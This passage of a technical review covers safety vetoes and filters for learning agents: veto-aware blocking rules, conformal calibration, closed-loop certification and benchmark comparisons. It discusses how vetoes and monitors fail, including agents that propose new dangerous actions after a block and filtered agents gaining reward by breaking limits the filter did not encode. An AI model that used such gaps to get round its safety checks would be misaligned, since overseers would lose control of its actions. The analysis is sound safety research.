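Once training ends, the agent's policy is fixed, but its proposals can still depend on earlier vetoes. A blocked cart is in a different position from one that was allowed to move, and a language-model agent may read that the veto refused its last action. Ray proves that records of an agent running without a veto can't be used to determine how much this matters.

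The proof uses two systems that each make two proposals. The estimator gives every proposal the same score, so it cannot distinguish dangerous proposals from safe ones. The first proposal is dangerous with probability q. If the first proposal runs, the second is always safe in both systems, so without a veto the systems behave identically and the estimator has the same error rates on both.

They differ only after a block. In system A, the next proposal is safe. In system B, it is dangerous with probability p. Suppose the veto must let no danger through, at the lowest possible cost in blocked safe proposals. It has to block the first proposal in both systems. In A it can then stop blocking, but in B it must block the second proposal as well. The expected numbers of safe proposals blocked are

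A: 1 − q

B: (1 − q) + (1 − p)

With q = 2% and p = 50%, these are 0.98 and 1.48. Both systems produce the same unfiltered records, so collecting more would not help tell them apart. A tester has to run the agent with the veto on and observe what it proposes after a block. The one-step trade-off between misses and false blocks is therefore not enough to predict a veto's effect over an episode.

### Weighing a proposal against what follows a block

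Ray also derives a blocking rule that takes the agent's response into account. Let p now be the probability that the current proposal is dangerous, λ the cost of executing a danger, and w the cost of blocking a safe proposal. Let Γ be the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after allowing the proposal. The veto should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

If blocking makes no difference to the future, Γ is zero. With λ = 9 and w = 1, the rule then gives the cart's usual threshold of 0.10. For other values of Γ, the threshold becomes

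0.10 + Γ/10

The threshold rises to 0.15 if blocking tends to prompt another dangerous proposal and adds 0.5 to later losses. It falls to 0.05 if blocking leads the agent to a safer plan and reduces later losses by 0.5.

A dangerous fallback increases the expected loss from blocking, just as a bad response from the agent does. The cart's emergency stop has a one-in-ten risk of a skid over the edge, which adds 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to the expected later loss. If allowing the proposal would bring no later loss, the best threshold is therefore 0.19. At a risk of 0.15, allowing the proposal has an expected loss of 1.35, while blocking it has an expected loss of 1.75, made up of 0.85 for the possible false block and 0.9 for the stop. A veto threshold fixed at 0.10 would wrongly block this proposal, even with perfectly accurate scores.

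### The value of remembering a block

Ray applies the rule to a small invented model in which the agent makes one more proposal if its first is blocked. If the first is allowed, the episode ends. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and is then dangerous with probability 0.8. Otherwise it gets a low score and is dangerous with probability 0.2.

The second proposal always scores 0.2, but its true risk depends on what the veto blocked. The true risk is 0.6 after a high-scoring proposal, so the score understates it threefold, and 0.02 after a low-scoring one, so the score overstates it tenfold.

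At most 5% of episodes may end in an executed danger. For each kind of veto, the cheapest way to meet this limit is to pick one of two fixed plans at random at the start of each episode:

| What the veto uses | Plans and how often it uses them | Safe proposals blocked per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | After a high first score, always block both proposals. After a low one, allow it (35%) or block it and allow the second (65%) | 0.551 |
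| The current score and the step number | Block high first scores and all second proposals (42%), or block everything (58%) | 0.863 |
| One threshold for both steps | Block only high scores (14%), or block everything (86%) | 1.137 |

The single threshold has about twice the loss of the veto with a memory, although both receive the same scores. Blocking only high scores stops just 0.08 safe proposals per episode, but 36% of episodes then end with the agent executing a dangerous action. Two-thirds of these actions are second attempts after a high-scoring proposal was blocked, and they pass the threshold because they score only 0.2.

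The probabilities are invented, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about real agents, although Ray's reruns with language-model agents confirm that blocks can lead to new violations. A veto can benefit from its memory only if it has estimates of the risk after each kind of block, which are 0.6 and 0.02 in this example. Those estimates must come from runs with the veto on, and they may become inaccurate when further training changes how the agent responds.

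## What calibration and certificates guarantee

Blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so an error rate measured without the veto may not hold once the veto is on. This is a problem for any method that uses recorded errors to bound future failures. Accurate risk scores do not provide such a bound either. Zhong and colleagues trained their collision predictor to be well calibrated, but they attribute every safety guarantee of their system to a fixed check on the robot's geometry and motion limits, which the learned scores cannot override.

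### Setting a threshold from dangerous examples

Conformal calibration uses dangerous actions that played no part in training the estimator. In the version that Mootz and colleagues use, the designer chooses a permitted miss rate δ, such as 2%, and then takes three steps:

1. Score n held-out dangerous actions and rank the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = δ(n + 1), rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, and block every action that scores at or above it.

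With 99 dangerous actions and δ = 2%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. The method guarantees that a new dangerous action from the same source as the others will pass with probability at most δ. Its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and it passes only if it takes one of the lowest k. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ.

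This argument holds even if the estimator is poor. An estimator that assigns random scores also meets the 2% limit, but it blocks about 98% of safe actions.

The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but successive steps of one episode usually don't, because each state resembles the one before it. Mootz and colleagues took one dangerous action from each of 598 episodes, so their threshold for a 2% miss rate was the 11th-lowest score.

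Since k must be at least 1, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 dangerous examples, or 49 for a miss rate of 2%. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the guarantee blocks everything. Ray calibrated 23 language models for a 5% miss rate, which requires 19 examples. Each half of the 35 malicious instructions contained only 17 or 18, so the thresholds for all 23 models blocked everything.

### An average over calibration sets

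The 2% miss rate is an average over all possible calibration sets. Suppose the cart's designer has 49 dangerous examples, so the threshold is the lowest of their scores. The true miss rate then exceeds 2% for 37% of possible calibration sets (0.98⁴⁹) and exceeds 5% for 8% of them. The designer has only one set and cannot tell whether it is one of those with a higher miss rate.

A stronger promise holds for the calibration set in hand, with a stated confidence. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain it by subtracting

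√( ln(1/c) / (2n) )

from the permitted error rate before choosing the rank, where c is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading set. For a 2% rate and 95% confidence, the result is positive only with at least 3,745 examples. This formula is convenient but cautious. If the designer uses the lowest score as the threshold, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2% is exactly 0.98ⁿ for continuous scores, which falls below 5% at 149 examples.

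Even then, the veto can miss far more of one particular kind of danger, as it did with the block in the maze.

### From one action to a whole episode

Limiting the miss rate for each action can also limit the risk over an episode. Ray divides the permitted episode risk by the number of steps, which is valid even if the steps are not independent. For a 5% risk over 200 steps, the miss rate at each step can be at most 0.025%, and calibration needs at least 3,999 dangerous examples.

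That calculation allows for every proposal being dangerous. If the designer knew that at most 2% of proposals would be dangerous with the veto on, a miss rate of 1.25% would be enough, and the minimum would fall to 79 examples.

Ray also shows how to avoid the division by treating each episode as one calibration case. The designer records the lowest score of any dangerous action in the episode, or infinity if there was none, and ranks these values as before. A 5% episode risk then requires only 19 episodes. The episodes must now be exchangeable, and the veto is likely to break that condition. If the cart's calibration episodes ran without a veto, each ended at the first fall and contained at most one fatal proposal. With the veto on, the cart continues after a block and may propose another dangerous action.

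### A margin calibrated on safe runs

The same ranking method can set a margin for a filter that predicts the next state. The designer ranks the filter's prediction errors on held-out steps and picks a margin at least as large as, say, 90% of them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, calculate how much of this coverage remains when conditions change. Their filter corrects a cruise-control program that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Coverage is still at least 90% − d, where d is the largest difference in any event's probability between the errors met in calibration and those met in use, but they did not estimate d.

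Coverage alone also does not guarantee safety. An error in the car's predicted speed changes the gap it needs, so a guarantee for the next step requires a margin about 1.8 times the calibrated one. The default filters leave out this factor, so their results do not test the guarantee.

The filter itself can cause the change in conditions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which this change turns a perfectly safe system into one that always fails. In terms of the cart, let x be its distance from the stair edge and u the motor command. The learned model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model gets the direction of motion wrong.

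For calibration, the cart always uses the command −0.3. In reality this moves it away from the edge, and every run is safe. A margin that covers the largest error in 90% of two-second runs is about 1.34. The filter then requires the model to predict enough movement away from the edge:

u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x

From any starting point within a metre of the edge, the command is at least 0.84, which actually drives the cart towards the edge, and the cart goes over in less than a second. The model's error exceeds the margin in every run, and a larger margin would only make the filter push the cart harder towards the edge.

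Other papers also acknowledge that calibration data may not match the conditions of use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) subtracts a conformal margin from a learned safety value, but warns that control may switch between the agent and the fallback differently in use than it did in the calibration data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) finds that exchangeability fails at every policy update.

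### Recalibrating after each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by changing the margin in rounds. In each round, they run the filter with its current margin r, measure the errors, and find the level q that covers the required share of runs. The next margin r' must also allow for the errors that the change of margin will cause:

r' ≥ q + κ |r' − r|

Here κ limits how much the largest error in a run can grow per unit change in the margin. Suppose the cart's current margin is 0.10 metres, the measured level is 0.12 metres and κ is 0.25. A new margin of 0.12 metres would be too small, because the change could add as much as 0.005 metres of error. The smallest valid margin is 0.127 metres.

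In each round, the next filter keeps a run safe with at least the required probability, at a chosen confidence level over the calibration data. The proof assumes that the filter's condition always has a solution and that κ is a valid limit. Calculating κ requires limits on how sharply the true system, the model and the filter's actions can change, and the calculated value grows exponentially with the length of the run. The simple formula for r' also requires κ to be below 1. An agent that is still learning adds another source of change, which a limit on the margin's effect alone does not cover.

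### Reweighting a safe policy's records

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using conformal sets to choose a policy loses the guarantee, because the choice depends on the calibration data and favours policies whose risk the estimate understates.

They start instead from a policy the designer already trusts, and weight each of its recorded actions by the new policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the trusted policy's. Suppose the cart's trusted policy dashes 10% of the time and turns otherwise, while the new one dashes 60% of the time. Each recorded dash counts six times, and each recorded turn 0.44 times. If dashes fail 5% of the time and turns 1%, the estimated risk is 3.4% under the new policy, up from 1.4% under the trusted one.

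The method caps this ratio, starting with a cautious cap and raising it for as long as the estimated risk, with an allowance for limited data, stays within the user's limit. The cap limits how far the new policy can depart from the trusted one, so no separate risk score has to veto its actions.

The resulting bound applies to the expected loss. It still holds when the policy changes because the designer knows how that change alters the probability of each action. But the environment must stay the same, and the trusted policy must sometimes take the action in question so that there are examples of it to reweight.

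Prinster and colleagues tested the method on problems such as molecule design, where each proposal can be judged separately. But the cart's actions also determine its later states, so the weights would multiply over an episode. A record of three dashes in a row would count 216 times, so a few records would dominate the estimate.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference drops the exchangeability assumption and corrects the filter as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses it in ACoFi, one of the filters that failed to detect the slippery zone in time. ACoFi's critic gives high values to safe actions. After each step, the filter measures how far the action's value exceeded the training target calculated from the new observation. It then allows for such gaps when it evaluates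 the next action.

The size of the allowance depends on a working error rate m. The allowance covers a share 1 − m of the gaps so far, and m changes after every step. With a target error rate of 20%, the update in their simpler car simulation is

m ← m + 0.05 (0.20 − error)

where "error" is 1 if the latest gap exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not. An error lowers m by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a step without one raises m by 0.01. If m gets low enough, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback takes over.

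If m starts at 0.20, the share of steps with an error differs from 20% by at most 17/T after T steps. In a 200-step episode, up to 57 steps (28.5%) could have errors. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is 21.7%. This bound holds for any sequence of gaps, so neither the veto nor a change of policy can invalidate it.

However, it limits only how often the learned value falls short of its own predicted bound. It does not directly limit collisions or the probability that any one episode fails. A step with an infinite allowance never counts as an error, even if the fallback crashes the car. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. To connect it with real safety, they assume that errors in the learned value tend to appear when real safety is falling, which was not the case in the slippery zone.

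Their tests also use the learned value to count unsafe steps. In a simulated task where a car drives to goals among obstacles, 25 runs of 1,000 steps gave these averages:

| Filter | Steps with an unsafe learned value | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 20% target | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

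ACoFi kept the learned value high much more reliably than the fixed threshold did, while using the fallback about as much. But the table doesn't include collision counts, so it does not show how much real safety improved. Both filters also kept the car from reaching most of its goals.

Adaptation did not help in the cruise-control tests of Zhou and colleagues, which directly measured the distance to the car ahead. A well-chosen fixed margin kept 162 of 180 episodes safe, compared with 157 for adaptive conformal inference and 156 for a margin based on recent errors. Setting a minimum for the two changing margins raised their coverage from about 84% to over 90% but made no difference to safety, apparently because the extra coverage fell on steps where it did not matter.

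### Testing the whole system on fresh episodes

Kushwaha and Biron avoid having to predict how the filter will change the episodes by testing the agent and the filter together. They freeze both after training and define an unsafe episode as one that breaks a limit the filter protects. Before the test, they also fix an acceptable risk of 5%, a confidence of 95% and a list of margins, which are 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 times the filter's existing margin. For each margin in turn, they:

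1. Run 300 fresh episodes and count the unsafe ones.
2. Calculate how likely a system with a risk of exactly 5% would be to have that few or fewer.
3. Continue to the next margin if this probability is at most 5%. Otherwise, stop and keep the last margin that passed.

The second step uses an exact binomial test. A margin passes if at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe. For shorter tests, the limits are 4 of 200, 1 of 100 and 0 of 59.

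The fixed order keeps the probability of returning a margin with too high a risk at or below 5%, however many margins the procedure tests. The procedure can return such a margin only if the first one on the list whose true risk exceeds 5% passes its test. The episodes are new, so the count is a fair sample of that margin's risk, and the margin passes with probability at most 5%. If it fails, the procedure stops without testing the later margins.

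The proof assumes that episodes are drawn independently from the frozen system. It holds even if the model is inaccurate, steps within an episode are dependent, or larger margins are not safer. The veto cannot violate the assumption, because it is part of the system being tested.

### How many systems passed

Kushwaha and Biron trained 80 filtered policies on eight tasks, half with the learning algorithm SAC and half with PPO. They certified all 40 SAC policies and 28 of the 40 PPO policies, 68 in total. Each certified policy then ran for 200 further episodes, of which no more than 4% were unsafe.

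Some of the policies without a certificate may still have had a risk below 5%. A system with a true risk of 3% has only about a 45% chance of passing a test of 300 episodes. PPO policies on the 3D quadrotor had a risk of about 3%, and 3 of 10 passed.

On the quadrotor and pole tasks, the SAC policies passed even with a margin of zero. The two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, needed larger margins and lost reward. On Walker, the certified margins cut the share of unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1%, but the return fell from 2,546 to 318. On HalfCheetah, the unsafe share fell from 28% to 0.1% and the return from 2,710 to 1,878. Kushwaha and Biron explain that the certified robots are safe largely because they move slowly.

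The test also works for agents that trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added one. Most of the gain came from the 40 policies trained on reward alone, of which 12 passed without the filter and 35 passed with it. On the running tasks, the average return of these reward-only policies fell from 7,267 to 543 with the filter.

### Where a certificate stops applying

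A certificate covers one frozen controller. Any later change to the agent's policy, the estimator or the margin requires a new test, so the certificate does not cover training, and a margin that keeps adapting cannot be certified.

The guarantee also covers only the failures that the designer chose to count. On the 3D quadrotor's path-following task, all five SAC policies passed, even though the filtered agents broke other limits, such as those on speed and angle, on 12.6% of steps.

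The certificate holds only if the starting states and the environment match those in the test. The 3D quadrotor agents that failed with 5% extra weight had all passed the test without it. Testing on a mixture of conditions helps, and 19 of 20 SAC quadrotor policies passed on a mixture of six. But the certificate then limits only the average risk across the mixture. With six equally likely conditions, an overall risk of 5% could mean 30% in one condition and none in the rest.

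The order in which margins are tested can prevent a safe system from passing. On the pole tasks, the largest margin was tested first and made the filter's requirements impossible to meet together, so every policy failed and the procedure stopped. Kushwaha and Biron then set a second order, starting from the existing margin, and certified all 20 policies on fresh episodes. Because they chose this order after the first had failed, the chance of a wrong certificate over both stages is up to 10%, rather than 5%.

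Sometimes no margin works. In one navigation task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push away from a wall, but the filter checked only one step ahead. Larger margins required corrections that the robot could not make in one step, and none of the five SAC policies passed.

Certifying a low risk also takes many episodes. To certify a risk of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure. That may be practical in a simulator, but testing on a physical robot takes much longer, and any unsafe episodes happen in the real world.

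### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it limits | Main assumption | Does the veto break the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | The chance that a dangerous action passes, averaged over calibration sets | Calibration and new dangerous actions are exchangeable | Yes, if blocks change which dangerous actions the agent proposes |
| Conformal threshold for whole episodes | The chance of at least one miss in an episode | Calibration and new episodes are exchangeable | Usually, because an episode continues differently after a block |
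| Recalibration in rounds | The chance that a run becomes unsafe, with stated confidence | A known limit on how a new margin changes the errors | No, if the limit is valid |
| Reweighted records | The expected loss of a new policy | Known action probabilities and an unchanged environment | Not applicable, since a cap on the policy replaces the veto |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The long-run share of steps on which the learned value falls short of its bound | None about the data | No, but the limit does not cover real failures |
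| Closed-loop certification | The chance of an unsafe episode, with stated confidence | Fresh, independent episodes of one frozen system | No, because the veto is part of the test |

A designer can use several of these methods in sequence. For the two running robots, Kushwaha and Biron adapted the margin during training, then froze it and used it as the starting point for the certification test.

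## Results from control benchmarks and physical robots

A certificate puts an upper bound on how often one frozen system fails, but it doesn't show whether a learned veto was the best way to make that system safe, so researchers compare vetoes with two simpler methods that change what the agent learns without blocking its actions. A reward penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unsafe step. A Lagrangian method, such as SAC-Lag, raises that amount while safety violations are above a set limit and lowers it while they are below.

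An agent trained by either method usually has to fail before it learns to avoid failing. A veto can prevent even the first failure, but only if its estimator has already learned from another agent's failures. A fair comparison therefore has to count failures separately before the agent starts the task, while it learns, and after training.

### The first safety critics

The 2020 experiments mainly counted failures during learning. Srinivasan and colleagues trained each agent on an easier task, where they tolerated failures, and then counted failures on a harder one. They compared SQRL with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no safety critic, and with four methods designed to limit risk.

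In the navigation task with two lava pits, every method learned to reach the goal, but SQRL fell into the lava in only 1% of cases. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. SQRL also learned more steadily here. A fall ends the episode, so SAC's reward dropped sharply whenever it tried an unsafe new way of running.

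These rates leave out falls during practice on the easier task. Suppose a robot falls in 30% of 1,000 practice episodes, and then in 5% of 2,000 episodes on the harder task with a critic, or 15% without one. It falls 400 times in total with the critic and 600 times without, so the critic reduces falls on the harder task by two thirds but total falls by only one third. SQRL also adds a penalty for predicted risk to the agent's objective, so its results show the combined effect of the penalty and the veto.

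Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks and counted failures from the start of training. The tasks were steering a point and a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm in two ways, and walking on four legs. Only the walking robot had a head start, a controller that could already stand. Over four training runs per task, CSC reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward.

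One of those earlier methods also used a learned veto, but with 20 critics instead of deliberate overestimates. That method and a constrained training method both eventually reached almost no failures per episode. CSC reached that level much sooner, but an evaluation of only the final policies would have shown little difference.

The tasks also differ in how much a single miss matters. In the trap tasks, the agent fails only after spending 25 steps inside traps, so it can survive several misses. In one of the pushing tasks, the episode ends as soon as the block topples.

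### Recovery RL and its success ratio

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, and on a physical surgical robot, with three. They scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted over the whole of training. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as well on the robot.

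The ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. With 100 successes, it is 101 for a method with no violations, 50.5 for one violation and 20.2 for four, so a single violation could account for a twofold advantage. The tuning may also have favoured Recovery RL, because the researchers chose the critic's discount and threshold to suit it and then used the same values for the other methods, although they tuned the penalty weights separately.

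Most of the benefit depended on data collected in advance. In a task where a simulated arm had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, performance was much worse when the critic and recovery policy started untrained. It dropped much less when they were trained in advance but not updated during the task. The system still performed well when the advance data was reduced from 20,000 recorded steps to 1,000.

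### Whether the critic or the fallback failed

The surgical robot had to use only camera images to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than both an unprotected agent and one trained with a Lagrangian method.

Thananjeyan and colleagues' check on who was in control at each violation gave these results for their two kinds of recovery policy, one trained directly on the critic's scores and one that plans ahead:

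| Task | Violations with the trained recovery policy in control | Violations with the planning recovery policy in control |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% | Not tested |

In the ordinary maze and block tasks, the critic raised an alarm before most violations, but the recovery policy could not prevent them. Some of those alarms may have come too late. On the surgical robot, the agent's own policy was in control at every violation, so the critic had not raised an alarm.

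Unless all the collisions were unlikely accidents, the critic's scores in these misses were far too low. Heavy discounting does not explain this. With the robot's discount factor of γ = 0.55 and threshold of ε = 0.05, a collision that is certain on the next step should score 0.55, and any action with more than about a 9% chance of an immediate collision should score above the threshold. A better recovery policy would not have helped, because the critic never triggered it.

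The choice of recovery policy mattered more in the block-lifting tasks, where planning worked much better than the directly trained policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a planner adds up the critic's scores over several predicted steps, which reduces the influence of any one wrong score.

### A veto that learns from scratch

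Later work tested a safety critic without advance data or an easier first task. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a simulated off-road car to drive fast without rolling over, and a simulated running robot, the Cheetah, to stay upright. They counted every failure in 250,000 steps, averaged over five training runs. One of the comparison methods was a veto in the style of SQRL, which resampled actions until one passed:

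| Method | Failures on flat ground (final speed, m/s) | Failures on bumpy ground (final speed, m/s) | Cheetah failures (final speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no protection | 287 (5.9) | 363 (4.2) | 152 (7.7) |
| Lagrangian method | 273 (5.9) | 315 (4.2) | 80 (7.5) |
| Safety critic with a veto | 245 (5.9) | 265 (4.0) | 63 (5.1) |
| RACER | 69 (6.8) | 100 (4.6) | 11 (9.6) |
| RACER without action limits | 108 (6.9) | 152 (4.7) | 26 (9.4) |

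The veto prevented only 15% of the rollovers on flat ground and 27% on bumpy ground. It prevented more than half of the Cheetah's failures, but the robot was a third slower. Stachowicz and Levine note that SQRL was designed to learn first from unfiltered actions, which their test did not allow, so the critic may have been worse at recognising safe actions. The result doesn't contradict the 2020 findings, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from the failures that occurred during pre-training.

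RACER limits the range of actions, such as the top speed, instead of rejecting individual actions. It raises the limit as its critics predict with more confidence that faster driving is safe. It also trains the agent on the average of its worst predicted outcomes instead of the average of all of them.

Suppose five critics predict the return of a fast turn. Four predict a certain return of 100, and one predicts a 50% chance of a crash with a return of 0, and a return of 100 otherwise. Pooling the predictions gives a 10% chance of a crash and an average return of 90. But if the agent considers only the worst 10% of outcomes, the turn is worth 0, so a single critic's prediction is enough to discourage it.

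RACER had far fewer failures than the veto even without the action limits, so much of its advantage came from this training objective. The limits helped most early in training, when the critics had learned least. To set the limits, the designer must know in advance which actions are cautious, which is easy for speed but not for every kind of action.

Stachowicz and Levine also trained a one-tenth-scale physical car on an outdoor course. RACER failed twice during training and SAC failed four times. Two of SAC's failures happened at more than 2 metres per second, but none of RACER's did. RACER's final laps took 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9 for SAC. The failure counts are too small to be strong evidence. If both methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about 34% of the time. The simulations are much stronger evidence because they include hundreds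 of failures.

### No violations on six tasks

Kushwaha and Biron ran a broader comparison in 2026. Six of their tasks came from Safe-Control-Gym, a benchmark in which simulated carts and quadrotors must stay within limits on position, angle and speed. They trained five agents per method on each task and tested each agent for 50 episodes. These are the shares of episodes that broke a limit the filter protects, for agents trained with SAC:

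| Task | Filter | Penalty | Lagrangian | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole, balancing | 0% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Cart with a pole, following a path | 0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 58.0% |
| Quadrotor in 2D, hovering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 39.2% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, hovering | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

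No violation in 250 episodes per task means, with 95% confidence, that the average risk for those five agents is below about 1.2%.

The last column shows how much unsafe behavior the filter had to prevent. The two pole tasks and the 2D path-following task are the real tests of the filter, because unprotected agents were already safe in at least 97% of episodes on the other three. On one of those three, the 3D path-following task, the filter changed 0.0% of steps after rounding.

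The violation rate also depended on the learning algorithm. With PPO in place of SAC, the filtered agents broke a protected limit in 2.8% of episodes on the 2D path-following task and in 6.0% on each 3D task. On 3D path-following, PPO agents without a filter also broke a limit in 6.0% of episodes, so the filter had no measurable benefit there.

Kushwaha and Biron then removed parts of their method to isolate the filter's effect. Their agents also train with a penalty for proposing actions that the filter would have to correct. Without this penalty, the SAC agents remained just as safe. With the penalty but no filter, 62% of episodes were unsafe on the pole path-following task and 38% on the 2D quadrotor path-following task. This is good evidence that the filter itself prevented the violations.

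### Penalties and the filter during training

The penalty method did almost as well as the filter on most of these tasks, but only with a suitable weight. With a tenth of the original weight, 26% and 56% of episodes on the two pole tasks became unsafe. With ten times the weight, the pole tasks were safe, but the return on the quadrotor tasks fell by 44–61%. The filtered agents used the same learning settings for all the pole tasks and for all the quadrotor tasks, with one correction penalty throughout. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that the filter still needs tuning, since someone has to choose the protected limits and the margin for each task.

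The filter's advantage was larger during training. On the 2D path-following task, the penalised agents ended up as safe as the filtered ones, but during training they broke limits 13.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 times for the filtered agents and 24.5 for the Lagrangian ones. On the pole path-following task, the rates were 10.4 for the penalised agents, 8.0 for the filtered ones and 11.3 for the Lagrangian ones. Violations during training matter little in a simulator, but on a physical quadrotor each one could cause damage.

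The pattern did not hold everywhere. On the 3D path-following task, filtered agents broke limits about as often during training as unprotected ones, because the filter did not cover the limits they broke. On Walker, the penalty method had the fewest violations during training.

### Limits the filter did not encode

The filter for the 3D quadrotor protected its minimum altitude and, when hovering, its heading and rate of turn. The benchmark also scores limits on speed and other angles. Counting all of them changes the comparison:

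| Method | Hovering: steps breaking any limit (return) | Following a path: steps breaking any limit (return) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.0% (222) | 12.2% (212) |
| Filter | 6.3% (223) | 12.6% (213) |
| Penalty | 0.0% (214) | 0.0% (192) |
| Lagrangian | 0.0% (218) | 0.0% (204) |
| Filter and Lagrangian | 0.0% (219) | 0.0% (204) |

The filtered agents broke the other limits about as often as agents with no protection. They also earned higher returns than the penalised and Lagrangian agents, which Kushwaha and Biron present as an advantage of the filter. But when Kushwaha and Biron added a Lagrangian term covering every limit, the violations disappeared, and so did almost all of the extra return. The filtered agents had probably earned more because they could break limits that constrained the other agents.

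Encoding more limits in the filter worked less well. Adding two more angles on the path-following task cut the share of steps with a violation from 12.6% to 8.1%, but lowered the return to 200. Adding heading and forward speed instead made the filter unreliable, and 21% of episodes broke a limit that the filter was supposed to enforce. Forward speed is harder to predict with a nearly linear model because the motors' effect on it depends on how far the quadrotor is tilted.

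Combining the filter with the Lagrangian term gave the best overall result here and, like the filter alone, produced no unsafe episodes on the pole tasks. However, the Lagrangian term limits only average cost, so nothing enforces the limits outside the filter at any single step.

### Safety-Gymnasium

Kushwaha and Biron tested four more tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks that measures unsafe behaviour. On the two running robots, a simple penalty did at least as well as the filter. Penalised agents broke the speed limit on 0.0% of steps on both robots and earned slightly more reward than the filtered agents, which broke it on 2.4% of Walker steps.

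The other two tasks test navigation. In Circle, the robot must circle quickly while staying inside a square. In Run, it must move quickly along a corridor without crossing the sides. The filter encoded every limit that the benchmark scores, so the agents could not gain by breaking limits outside it:

| Method | Circle: unsafe episodes (return) | Run: unsafe episodes (return) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% (58) | 67% (846) |
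| Filter | 0% (35) | 26% (838) |
| Penalty | 3% (38) | 6% (116) |
| Lagrangian | 11% (41) | 16% (834) |

On Circle, the filter was the safest method but had a lower return than the penalised and Lagrangian agents. Part of their extra return came from unsafe episodes.

On Run, the corridor task, the Lagrangian agents were safer than the filtered agents and earned about the same reward. The penalised agents had the fewest unsafe episodes but hardly performed the task. No filtered SAC policy received a certificate on Run, because the filter checks only one step ahead. On 10.6% of steps, no available action met the filter's requirement.

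Before training, Kushwaha and Biron had also checked the ratio of the largest one-step correction to the margin, treating a value below 2 as a warning. The ratio was 0.91 on Run, where the filter failed, and 1.38 on Circle, where it worked. The ratio was correctly lower on Run, but both tasks fell below the warning level.

### Disturbances that training did not include

Kushwaha and Biron next changed the simulated quadrotors without retraining the agents. They ran 100 episodes for each method and change. These are the shares of unsafe episodes in 3D, for hovering and then for following a path:

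| Change | Filter | Penalty | Lagrangian | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions delayed by one step | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% |
| Constant downward force, 3% of weight | 0%, 0% | 1%, 16% | 0%, 0% | 18%, 69% |
| 5% lighter | 26%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 61%, 0% |
| 5% heavier | 100%, 100% | 65%, 73% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The filter worked under the downward force but not with the extra weight. The penalised agents did best on the heavier quadrotor, although nothing checked their actions at run time. They may have learned to stay further from the limits, which would also explain their lower return under normal conditions.

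Replacing the learned model with the simulator's equations, which were 10 to 1,000 times more accurate, did not keep the heavier quadrotor safe. With the same agents, margins and starting states, it also made almost no difference under the other disturbances, except for the lighter quadrotor when hovering. Even with the simulator's equations, a one-step delay made 93% and 100% of episodes unsafe on the pole tasks.

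Kushwaha and Biron conclude that disturbances and the limited power of the motors caused most of the failures, rather than errors in the learned model. If the quadrotor is descending at 0.5 metres per second, its 10% reserve of thrust normally stops it within about 13 centimetres. With 5% more weight, stopping with the same thrust takes about 27 centimetres. A filter designed for the normal weight may therefore apply full thrust when the heavier quadrotor is already too low to stop.

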